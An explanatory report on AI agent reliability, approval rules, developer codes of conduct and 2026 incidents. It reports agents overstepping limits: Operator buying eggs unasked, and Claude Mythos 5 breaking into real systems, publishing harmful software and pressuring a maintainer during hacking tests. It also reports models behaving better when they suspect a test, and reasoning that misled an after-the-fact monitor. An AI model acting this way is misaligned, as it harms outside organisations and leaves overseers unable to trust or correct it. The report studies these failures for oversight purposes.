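Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Average success rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Most models handled broken tools and changed database formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

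The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success better than before. But on the research tasks they had become no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the latest had become worse. This finding matters most for letting agents act alone, because an agent with this weakness can't be relied on to ask for help at the right moment. Someone else has to decide in advance when it must stop and ask.

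The most recent models broke far fewer customer-service rules, such as checking a customer's identity, than earlier ones did, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Rabanser and colleagues keep these violations out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 percent. The study is limited because it used only 26 tasks and relied on another AI model to judge violations, and developers have since released stronger models.

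### What an agent may do unasked

Developers and employers mostly sort actions into three groups. The table compares an ordinary employee with OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, released in January 2025, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code on its default settings.

| | Unasked | With approval | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Search websites and fill a shopping basket | Place an order or send an email | Make bank transfers or decide on job applications |
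| Claude Code | Read the project's files | Edit files and run most commands | Anything the user or employer has put on a list of forbidden actions |
| Junior analyst at a bank | Look up accounts and prepare a payment | Send the payment, with a second signature | Sign off their own payment |

Neely (2026) observes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a brilliant analyst still doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. The same distinction applies to AI agents, but many companies settle both questions at once when they install one.

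Some of these limits are firmer than others. A bank's payment system won't release the money without the second signature, however confident the analyst is. A limit that exists only in an agent's training is learned behaviour, and is as uncertain in its reliability as the rest of what the agent has learned. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before buying anything, but it once bought a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without asking.

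Rabanser and colleagues think agents should have to be more reliable the more independently they act. In their view, an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. The difference is that a person who reviews the assistant's work can correct each mistake before it takes effect. This kind of correctability, whether through a reviewer or an undo button, supports giving agents more freedom.

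The Hand formula gives a rough test of when to require approval. Asking is worthwhile if

cost of asking < *P* × *L* × *d*

where *P* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause and *d* is the chance that the reviewer would catch it. Suppose a review takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, worth about 83 cents. If an edit goes wrong one time in 1,000 and costs $500 to put right, the expected loss is 50 cents, so asking isn't worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer. If an agent wants to delete a live database and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is $100. Asking is then worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only one such mistake in a hundred. A working backup would shrink *L* and could move the deletion into the first group.

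### Whether people read what they approve

That test depends heavily on *d*, and people often approve requests without reading them. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied people installing apps on Android phones, which at the time listed the permissions each app requested. Only 17 percent paid attention to the list, and 3 percent of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

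Programmers may be more careful than phone users, but *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. To judge how careful users are, we would need to know what share of harmful requests they refuse, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

Asking too often probably lowers that share. An agent that makes 200 requests a day, at 30 seconds each, takes 100 minutes of someone's time. If only five of those requests could do serious damage, the company could have the agent ask about only those five and allow five minutes for each. Review would then take 25 minutes a day, and each dangerous request would get ten times as much attention.

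Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that such a narrow rule is feasible, because only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its sample looked irreversible. That figure is an estimate by a model that couldn't see whether backups existed, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. Companies can also reduce permission requests by confining an agent to a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer where it can't damage anything else. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut these requests by 84 percent.

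Another option is to have a second AI model review the agent's requests. Anthropic's reviewer, called auto mode, missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. A 17 percent miss rate is poor for dangerous actions. But a person who read a random 17 percent of requests would miss at least 83 percent of the bad ones, so the AI model may still be better at reviewing routine work.

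The useful work lost to strict approval rules is harder to estimate than the harm from delaying driverless cars. An agent that stops at midnight to ask a question does nothing more until someone answers in the morning, and some tasks wouldn't be worth starting if someone had to watch. There is no figure for this lost work to compare with the databases saved. Companies could get one fairly cheaply by randomly assigning similar teams to stricter or looser rules and recording both the finished work and the damage.

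### Rules stricter than those for staff

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company asked for public comments and means the code to guide development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Among other rules, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

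Few employers hold people to the second rule. Staff routinely bend minor rules to get their work done, and employers depend on this so much that unions can disrupt a business by "working to rule", which means doing exactly what the rules require. A model under Microsoft's code would always work to rule. Some useful tasks would go unfinished, though a person could often authorise an exception.

The stated aim of the code is to keep people in control. Microsoft therefore wants strict rules in order to preserve people's ability to correct models, which the correctability argument takes for granted. A model that works around an inconvenient rule might also work around a restriction meant to fix it. This reason for strict rules would be even stronger if retraining were slow and unreliable, because people would then rely more on restrictions and shutdown.

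Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies treat models like trusted insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control without being malicious. Much of his advice is what careful companies already do with staff: verify who they are, limit their access and keep a log. Other parts are stricter than most employees would accept. He says every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and the company should assume from the start that the model is compromised.

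Nadella argues for limits on agents because models are hard to understand, which is close to the opposite of saying they are easy to correct. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, so he thinks companies need limits outside the model that work whether or not anyone understands it. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the incidents with the eggs and the deleted database both support it.

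Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people live by. It rules out even white lies, such as pretending to like a disappointing present. *Truthful AI* had proposed something similar, partly because honesty should have fewer drawbacks for machines. The constitution relies more on people's need to be able to believe what AI systems tell them as those systems gain influence, and on the number of people Claude talks to. A lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. The constitution also mentions that copies of the same model can make correlated errors.

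None of this depends on Claude being easy to retrain. Another part of the constitution does concern correction, and asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, because training is imperfect and may have given a model bad values that nobody has noticed. Like the rule in Microsoft's code, this one exists to protect people's ability to make corrections.

The honesty rule is probably the easiest of these to justify, since a ban on white lies prevents very little useful work. The rule about failing tasks prevents more, and it makes most sense while a model's judgement about exceptions is unproven. A company could relax it for particular kinds of work as the model shows good judgement, much as it would with a new employee.

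### Security tests that reached real systems

Events in 2026 tested how well developers can find and correct this sort of fault. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

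The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July during tests in which it had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. All these tests ran with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

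Condemning an AI agent's break-in at an unrelated company doesn't require a special standard for machines, since a human security tester who did the same would probably face prosecution. But a human tester would also normally have a written list of permitted targets. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, so the people who set up the exercises share the blame.

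Anthropic was slow to find the fault, even though it had a full record of what its models did. One of its incidents happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But once Anthropic knew what to look for, it searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. No employer could check its staff's past conduct so thoroughly. Withdrawal was again quick in UK AISI's case, which it reports stopping within about an hour of discovering the incident.

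Diagnosing the problem took longer, and Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. In July the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, which would make the incidents mostly a problem with the set-up. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic searched the training data but found no single cause.

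In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation by replaying the incident in simulation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After a handful of edits, when they asked it separately whether an attack would harm someone, it usually answered correctly that it would. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

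So the model could already give the right answer, and teaching it that real people get hurt would not have fixed the fault, just as more pictures of flashing lights would not have helped Waymo's cars. The explicit ban was a simple correction that stopped most attacks, but it still failed 12 percent of the time. It therefore can't replace cutting off internet access, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its incidents altogether.

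One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made a persuasive case that nothing real was at stake. Google's training penalty had shown another way written reasoning can mislead the people who rely on it. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better in Anthropic's tests, and auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

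### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic and AISI each simulated the incidents and tested newer models in the simulations. The first column shows how often a model took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation, and the second shows how often it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in AISI's 100 scenarios.

| Model | Anthropic's replay | AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% | 60% |
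| Claude Opus 5 | About 30% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |

The newer Claude models attacked less in both tests, but Opus 5's rate fell by a factor of less than three in one and by a factor of 60 in the other. Newer OpenAI models attacked more. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero isn't very reassuring either, because when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. A more capable model might get past those obstacles.

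The newer Claude models also wrote that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better training and how much to recognising the test. Anthropic is somewhat more hopeful. It found that adding certain training exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and thinks this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations.

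A simple calculation shows what recognition would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. Its measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − share of runs where it recognises the test) × Mythos 5's rate

Recognition alone could lower the rate from 60 to 1 percent only if Opus 5 recognised the test in about 98 percent of runs. That is possible, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, but it is unlikely, so training probably helped. In Anthropic's replay, recognition in about 63 percent of runs could explain the entire fall from 80 to 30 percent.

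By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real target, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

AI models can behave more carefully when they think they are being tested, as learner drivers do with an examiner in the car. But an examiner can assume that someone who drives well during the test is at least able to, and the police can watch the roads afterwards. Developers already know that these models are able to behave well. They need to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, and that may become harder to observe in a simulation with each generation. If nobody can check that a correction worked, it is a weak reason to give an agent more freedom or to promise that its developer will meet a higher standard.

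Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and it found no sign that the models had pursued their own goals or tried to hide what they did. That is a good reason not to take coding agents away from everyone. But it offers little reassurance to an employer who wants to leave an agent alone overnight with a difficult task and wide access, because the incidents happened under roughly those conditions, in runs of 10 to 34 hours.

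### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a copy and run it without the developer's help. The developer can release a better version later, but it can't take back the old copies or make people switch. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the uncorrected version.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable of hacking before publishing the weights in early November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

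The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a company can't remove much of it without making the model worse at work that customers want. Leaving material out of training can be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which users with the weights can often reverse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without certain biological material stayed ignorant of it through considerable later training meant to teach it. Hacking may be harder to keep out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

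Publishing a model's weights is nearly irreversible, so the option-value argument for waiting applies almost fully. Before publishing them, a developer should have to test the worst that a determined user could do with them, including after further training.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital or bank with its own copy can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes, without an unexpected update breaking it. It can also limit what the agent can access, as it would with a rented model. Those limits protect the institution from its own agent's mistakes, but not from an attacker who has downloaded the same weights and set no limits.
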